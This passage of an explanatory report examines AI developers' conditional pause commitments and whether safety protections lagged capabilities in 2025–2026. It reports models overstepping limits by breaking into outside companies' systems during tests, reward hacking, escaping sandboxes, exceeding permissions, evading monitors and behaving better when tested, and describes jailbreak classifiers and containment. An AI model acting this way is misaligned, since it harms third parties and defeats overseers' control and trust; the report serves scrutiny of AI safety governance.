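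Anthropic listed the individual security measures in an appendix, but it also described the result they had to achieve. Criminals and other non-state attackers had to be unlikely to steal the weights, and even states should not be able to steal them without significant expense. However, checking that a company has completed a list of steps is much easier than checking that a determined thief would fail, so in practice completing the list could become the test of whether security was good enough.

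The standard for misuse safeguards was harder to meet just by spending money. World-class experts had to try to extract dangerous information from the model, probably for at least many dozens of hours on each topic, and fail. Anthropic thought a model might not pass if the company released its weights or let customers fine-tune it without moderation. But the test applied only to deployment, so failing it would not stop Anthropic from training the next model.

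Anthropic expected its ASL-3 requirements to be difficult to meet and to become a real constraint within a year or two. It thought meeting the requirements for higher levels might depend on research breakthroughs. A long pause was therefore most likely at the levels Anthropic had not yet defined.

### The 2024 version and its replacement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective 15 October 2024) kept a condition on training. Its summary described the original policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic now wanted its approach to be proportional to the risk, open to revision, and suitable for other companies to copy.

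Version 2 also let Anthropic use interim measures if it could not meet the required standard straight away. These had to give the same level of assurance but could be quicker or simpler to put in place. If they were not adequate, Anthropic would replace the deployed model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if security was the problem. It would also pause the training of any comparably capable model until its security was sufficient. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

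Interim measures make sense if they provide the same protection in a simpler way. They also make a pause less likely, because a company's own executives decide whether the measures are good enough.

Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports with external review. The company's commitments about competitors are in a separate appendix.

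### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The trial version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, rated each model's risk after taking protections into account. OpenAI could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, but could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped the lower ratings and defined High and Critical as levels of capability. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

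| Area | A model is High if it can | What OpenAI requires at High | A model is Critical if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Strong security, and misuse safeguards before external release | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Strong security, misuse safeguards for external release, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
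| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant | Strong security | Fully automate AI research |

At the High level, a model's release must wait until misuse safeguards are in place. OpenAI also requires suitable security during development, but the table does not call for a halt if that security is late. At the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

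Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had specified the protections. But OpenAI would presumably also have to put them in place, because the framework requires protections that sufficiently reduce the risks of a Critical model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet written its Critical standard, but it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached that level. Anthropic had similarly left ASL-4 undefined in 2023. Even OpenAI's High standard gave little detail about which safeguards would be enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk at any level of danger, so readers can learn almost nothing from the phrase about what OpenAI has promised.

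The framework also leaves the decision with OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and tries to recommend further steps that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework to cover training and deployment together. It also began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

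One of OpenAI's new rules works like a small conditional pause. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a violation.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached Critical. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still developing a framework to formalize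 these practices.

By 18 November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access because developers could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

This differs from the 2025 framework, in which a test result at a named threshold triggers the halt. A company that must produce a satisfactory safety case before each major training run stops by default when it can't show that the run is safe. Some critics of RSPs asked for this in 2023. How much it restrains OpenAI will depend on who judges the safety cases and how strictly.

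### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

In its 2024 comparison, METR found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's mitigations were insufficient.

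Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was more flexible than Anthropic's 2023 policy. If a model reached a warning threshold before its mitigations were ready, Anthropic would have stopped training while it investigated. Google DeepMind would have paused further development or deployment, or taken other steps, such as running more precise tests. It still aimed to have the right mitigations in place before a model reached the dangerous level. More testing may be sensible if the first warning comes very early, but the company has to judge correctly how close the model is to the dangerous level.

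### What if a competitor goes ahead?

ARC Evals would let a developer continue scaling if less careful rivals went ahead, provided the developer admitted that scaling was no longer safe and that the danger was immediate. The developer would also have to keep working with governments to limit scaling by all developers, including itself.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to prevent the catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the exception to cover any case where another frontier developer was passing, or about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world.

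| Policy | When the exception applies | What the company may do | What it has to do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' model clause, 2023 | Other developers' scaling is unacceptably dangerous, and the company has tried every other way of preventing the risk | Continue scaling | Admit that its scaling is unsafe, and seek immediate limits on all developers |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments, and explain the case publicly as far as possible |
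| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer creates a serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | Judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |

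Anthropic justified the wider exception by arguing that its own contribution to the danger would be small if another company had already created most of it. This can be true. If anyone can already get detailed help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little by withholding the same help. The argument is weaker if the second company's model is more capable, or if the first company might still withdraw its model.

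Every developer could use the same reasoning at the same time. In 2023, Anthropic tried to prevent a "race to the bottom" by not counting other companies' language models when it measured how much risk its own models added. But under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could cite a competitor's poor protections as a reason to weaken its own.

OpenAI tries to limit this problem by requiring itself to remain more protective than the other developer and to share information that supports this claim. But if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be more protective. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is therefore more important, though OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

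OpenAI also has to admit less than ARC Evals wanted. It must announce that it has adjusted its safeguards, but it doesn't have to call its own development unsafe. ARC Evals thought developers would work harder on protections to avoid this admission. An executive who has to tell employees and governments that the company is creating an immediate risk of catastrophe has a strong reason to look for an alternative.

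By late 2026 OpenAI was also proposing a way to reduce the need for exceptions. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards requiring every developer to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. They wanted to keep companies from falling behind for being careful. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and wanted the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

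### How firm are the commitments?

The most detailed survey of these policies suggests that many companies have not firmly promised to pause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. The policies also often did not specify clearly who would make the final decision or could veto it.

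A company that says it "may consider" a pause can keep its promise by discussing one and deciding to carry on. Stelling and colleagues accept that this freedom may be practical when the science is so uncertain, but outsiders then struggle to predict what a company will do or to show that it has broken a commitment.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most could improve a great deal by copying one another. These scores predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge.

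Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, held companies to a demanding standard. They took their criteria from a framework that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos, who had criticised RSPs on similar grounds in 2023, helped write both the framework and the survey. The low scores partly reflect how new AI risk management is. The survey also assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do.

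According to the findings, companies often promised to develop mitigations later without specifying them, so outsiders could not judge whether the plans were adequate until the danger was close. This was especially true of loss of control over AI systems, where companies typically described open research questions instead of protections. If a policy also makes pausing discretionary, the company may lack protections and have no firm duty to wait for them.

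Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that several companies measured their risks relative to their competitors'. They warned that measuring risk this way could let companies lower their standards together. They concluded that the policies were better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them accountable.

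### Does the law require a pause?

California's SB 53 does not impose a general duty to pause. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. If a company's framework includes a firm promise to pause, breaking that promise might be unlawful, while a vaguer promise would be harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York legislators amended their RAISE Act to follow California's approach, and it also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

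The European Union's code of practice comes closer to a conditional pause. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves within the code's requirements.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds sufficient protections. It may approve continued development and internal use where the risk is acceptable, but the section on safety mitigations contains no explicit instruction to halt development where the risk is unacceptable. That instruction appears in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI uses partly for practices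 that go beyond its legal obligations.

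## Have protections in fact lagged behind capabilities?

Protections were ready, or nearly ready, when models reached the first thresholds in 2025 and early 2026, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to pause. From the spring of 2026, protections fell behind several times. The gaps whose length is known usually lasted a few weeks. Only one halt followed from a threshold a company had written down in advance. Companies decided on the other halts as problems came up, mostly after a model had done something it shouldn't have.

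The table gives the companies' own judgement of whether their protections were ready.

| Case | What triggered it | Protection needed | Ready? | Length of gap | Was there a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed it | Safeguards against jailbreaks, and security against capable non-state thieves | Yes, after a late change to the security standard | None reported | No |
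| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution | Misuse safeguards and strong security | Yes | None reported | No |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution | The same, plus protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use | Yes for release | None reported at the time | No |
| Anthropic, training tasks, April 2026 | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | Checks that training does not reward cheating | No | About a month | Freeze on changes, decided at the time |
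| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Agents broke into another company's systems during a test | Containment and monitoring | No | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest run | Yes, decided at the time |
| Anthropic, July and August 2026 | Models reached outside systems during tests | Containment and monitoring | No | Several weeks; some training tasks still on hold on 31 August | Yes, decided at the time |
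| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Tighter security, wider monitoring, stronger misuse safeguards | No | 25 days from the warning to OpenAI's judgement that it could release the model | Partial halt, based on a prior commitment |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A research model gained limited internet access | Containment | No | 11 days | Yes, decided at the time |
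| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model fell short in alignment tests | Evidence that it stays within its permissions | No | Unknown | Release shelved, apparently as a judgement call |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Misuse safeguards fell below Anthropic's standard; it also wanted more time before its next training run | Better classifiers, monitoring and security | No | At least six weeks for training; open-ended for releases | Yes, decided at the time |

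### The first thresholds

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3 protections. Under the policy of the time, a model needed these protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet shown that it was far enough below one. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. A critical forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, cites a TIME report that evaluators thought the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

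According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3 protections, but the company began putting them in place because it expected that a model soon would. Karnofsky had hoped that conditional commitments would lead companies to plan this way.

To prevent misuse, ASL-2 had relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Its plan for ASL-3 added classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. More powerful classifiers look for possible jailbreaks afterwards. The model still doesn't refuse reliably, but someone who gets past its refusals now has to get past the classifiers too. Anthropic also exempts some users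 from the blocking, so the protection depends partly on choosing those users well.

It is harder to say whether the security was ready. ASL-3 required stronger defences than ASL-2, which had covered only opportunistic attempts to steal the weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to address. These were employees who had or could request access to systems that process the weights.

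One argument for the change is that stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder than stopping an outsider, so a company might reasonably leave that requirement to a higher level. But Karnofsky's description of adequate security had included protection against thieves with help from insiders. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic met its standard or changed the standard to one it could meet. If its defences against insiders weren't good enough in early May, the revision removed a lag without improving security.

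OpenAI's first High designation was similar. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests, bringing in outside experts and adding security controls. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and other tools to carry out tasks, and treated it as High without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. In cybersecurity, OpenAI first applied the label in February 2026, to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had already been planning as though each new model could be High.

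In all three cases, the company gave its model the stricter treatment when the test results were inconclusive. This is the cautious approach that the 2023 advocates wanted, and it eases some of the worry that companies would exploit ambiguous results. However, caution required little sacrifice here, because a company whose protections are ready can accept a higher classification and still release its model on time. These cases are good evidence that companies can prepare for a threshold, but they provide little evidence about what companies do when they haven't prepared.

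These were also the easier requirements, since none of the levels called for security that could keep out a determined state. That much harder standard became part of the argument over Anthropic's pledge in 2026.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion into its systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company while taking a cybersecurity test.

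OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused work item by item. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

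OpenAI already had protections that might have prevented this incident, but had not applied them everywhere. Its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the incident, and concluded that they would have.

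Anthropic's incidents show why protections can be weak during tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. An outside evaluator's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The models were running without their cyber safeguards because evaluators have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. A capability test can therefore involve a model when it is most capable and least restricted. Bostrom's model of safety testing assumed that testing is harmless, but by the summer of 2026 this was false for cybersecurity.

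According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for several weeks. It had been relying mostly on one layer of defence, which was setting up the test environment correctly. Before resuming, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning was running again, though some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

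Anthropic blamed both security and alignment. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and may have explained away evidence they had reached the real internet. They were also willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, so it knew about them before July. It acknowledged that the tests were partly to blame, since evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

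### Slowdowns before the incidents

Anthropic's protections had already fallen behind in the spring, before any event had forced the company to act. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without properly doing the task. By then Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff and software could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments in its main training runs for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments.

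To test how much checking training tasks matters, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. This was Anthropic's own experiment, and people may act on simulated results too confidently, but it suggests that careful checking of training tasks is itself a protection. If so, a company's protections are lagging when it produces tasks faster than it can check them, even if capability tests don't detect the lag.

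Also in April, Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older controls weren't built for. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Most teams had met the conditions by early summer.

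This looks a lot like a small conditional pause, with a stated problem and a stated condition for ending it. Anthropic had noticed that it was behind and had worked hard to catch up. But it later acknowledged that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened. The commenter who complained in 2023 that companies could only respond to "risks that we notice" had described this kind of failure fairly well.

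### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's response to Astra is the closest case to what ARC Evals proposed in 2023. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection of the weights. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

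On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant amount of work was still on hold and that it was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that the safeguards were now good enough to release the model.

The halt followed partly from the rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework that development must stop at the Critical level. OpenAI went further than the rule requires by acting before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. But it also let some training and testing of Astra continue if the work met the new requirements, so whether this counts as halting development depends on how one reads the rule.

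The framework was less help in deciding what to require, because OpenAI worked out most of the requirements when it already had Astra.

The first sign of Critical capability in cybersecurity came about six months after the first High designation. OpenAI could have written a standard for the Critical level in that time if it had treated the task as urgent. Leaving the next level undefined until a model gets close works only if models approach it slowly enough to leave time to write the standard.

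The 25-day gap is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI set the standard, did the work and judged the result, so a short gap could mean that it worked quickly or that it set a low standard. OpenAI's tests do provide evidence of real improvement. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to jailbreak it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still gets past the model itself, though other safeguards may catch it.

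OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. This sensible precaution reduces the number of people the other safeguards have to stop. It also means the company could release the model without safeguards strong enough for everyone to have full access.

### A second escape and a shelved release

Less than three weeks after OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company contained the incident, blocked internet access for training and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted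 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI asked teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. Some agents reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

So OpenAI's August work had left weaknesses that its own models could find. That does not contradict the 1 September statement, since a public product and a research cluster need different protections. But it is a reason to be careful with the dates in the table, because each gap ends when the company says its protections are good enough, and in this case a new gap appeared almost immediately.

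On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This was the clearest case of an alignment problem alone delaying a release. OpenAI hadn't published a minimum alignment score for the model, so the decision seems to have rested on judgement.

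At the start of September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Within a month, OpenAI was holding back Astra's successor because that model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

Companies therefore can't assume that evidence of alignment carries over from one model to the next, even between closely related models. Security is different, since a well-isolated computing cluster usually stays useful when a new model arrives. Astra may also have been less well behaved than its perfect score suggests, because models can behave better when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025.

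### Anthropic's delays in November

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that AI companies had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026). He had thus come to accept the premise that protections could fall behind if companies carried on at full speed.

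On 30 November he announced three delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones. It had limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had also delayed the start of its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January.

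Press reports differ about which delay lasts six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the figure to the release of the latest model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, applied it to pre-training, and Lotz also gave January as the earliest date for pre-training. Their version fits better with the passage Johnson quotes, in which Amodei describes the release pause separately and says it will last until the classifiers improve.

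The pause on releases works like a conditional pause, although Anthropic had dropped its firm pledge by then. Anthropic compared its protections with a standard, found they fell short, and held back the models. The delay to pre-training is different, because Anthropic said no incident or specific danger had prompted it. The company wanted time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that would better protect the weights. Amodei said the company might wait longer if he wasn't satisfied by January.

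Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so it accepted delays while new investors were watching. That makes it harder to dismiss these pauses as free publicity. They show that a company can stop without a binding promise, at least for some weeks, but not how it would behave if the missing protection took years to develop.

Amodei still rejects a complete halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The commentator thezvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out, or why he would then stop. The objection is fair, because all of Anthropic's known pauses were for problems that it expected to fix.

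### What outsiders have found

Most of this history comes from the companies, which decide what to test, how much to publish, and when a gap has closed. The table would not include a lag that a company missed or did not disclose.

Outsiders have supplied some of the evidence. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI announced its part in it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Without that inquiry, people outside Google might have found out much later or not at all.

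METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had more direct access. In a 2026 pilot review, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

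Outside reviewers may not see everything. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. thezvi thinks the companies have since fallen short, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property, and that a company could game its own risk reports. This is one critic's view, but the Google case shows that embarrassing events can stay private for months.

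The record therefore probably leaves out some lags. It may also make companies look more cautious than they were, because a delay can have several causes, including unfinished engineering, and a company has an obvious reason to emphasise safety when explaining one. This doubt applies less to OpenAI's pauses in July and September, which followed known incidents.

### Which protections fell behind?

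Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in security, misuse safeguards and alignment, among other areas. Protections have lagged further in some of these three areas than in others.

Misuse safeguards kept up with capabilities the longest. They were ready for ASL-3 and for both High designations, and OpenAI released Astra with stronger refusals and restricted access. Anthropic made the first clear admission of a lag in November 2026, when it decided that its classifiers weren't good enough for its next models. This delayed release but did not by itself require the company to stop training, as ARC Evals had suggested in 2023.

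Security includes both preventing the theft of model weights and containing the model itself. None of the cases in the table began with stolen weights, although Anthropic's review in April found that its defences were falling behind. The lag in containment is much clearer. Models reached outside systems at several companies, and OpenAI had to stop twice in one summer and autumn. The repairs took weeks and were mostly familiar engineering, such as stronger isolation, blocked network connections and wider monitoring. Monitoring also requires ongoing computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of the amount used by the model activity being monitored.

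Alignment is harder to assess because the companies had no agreed standard for models to meet, but the evidence for a lag is strong. Anthropic named two alignment failures behind its incidents, both of which it had seen in earlier models, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. OpenAI calls containment and monitoring a second layer of defence that cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

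ARC Evals had expected good security to be enough for a while, with alignment becoming essential only in the longer run. In 2026 security was too weak for that, so the models' behaviour mattered sooner than expected. Either a well-sealed test or a model that stays within its permissions is enough to limit the harm, so the July incidents happened only because both protections failed.

The pauses after these incidents ended once the companies had improved their containment and monitoring. OpenAI shelved a model for unauthorised behaviour, then resumed training three days later, on 1 October, after repairing its security. A company could therefore return to scaling once its security had caught up, while it was still behind on alignment.

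## Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause in 2026?

Anthropic dropped its pledge because the people in charge of its policy no longer thought that a pause by one company would make AI safer. They were no more hopeful about protections than before. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, saw no plausible way to have the next level of security ready in time. Prominent critics agreed with him, but argued about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were again proposing that AI development wait for protections, this time under rules covering every leading developer.

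### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no such commitment. It lists the protections Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it can't promise to adopt the second set alone.

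| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors | What every leading developer should be able to argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons, far more damaging than past catastrophes | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same is true of well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security against states |
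| Sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on its monitoring | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research new kinds of security, log and check all critical development work, test alignment, and get outside review of its reports | Users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

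Anthropic expected, but did not guarantee, that it would meet the industry standard for basic weapons and for sabotage. It made no such prediction for the more advanced weapons, and for automated research it wrote only that it broadly expected to lead the industry in reducing risk. In these last two cases, Anthropic openly allowed that its protections might lag behind the ones it considers necessary.

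The policy still contains a conditional pause, but the condition now depends on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that reach the research threshold in the last row. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument, and its own protections do not yet match theirs.

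Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and some of them are careless, which is the situation that most worried Anthropic. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

The new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's public models and from any internal ones that add significant risk. If Anthropic decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry but continues development partly because its own models add little to that risk, the report must compare its protections with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. This requirement keeps some of the candour that ARC Evals wanted from a company using the competitor exception.

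The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't promise to reach. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks in Anthropic's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. Less than two months later, it paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. A company can therefore meet its safety goals early while its safeguards still lag behind its models, because the goals measure the company's own progress and not what the next model will need.

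Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has the same main parts as version 3.0.

### Security against states

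Anthropic never fully defined its higher safety levels. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that people took them to require security against state-backed thieves, and perhaps safeguards that state-backed users could not jailbreak. Anthropic would have needed these protections once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.

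Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve the required security in that time without either pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by deploying models only in very limited settings.

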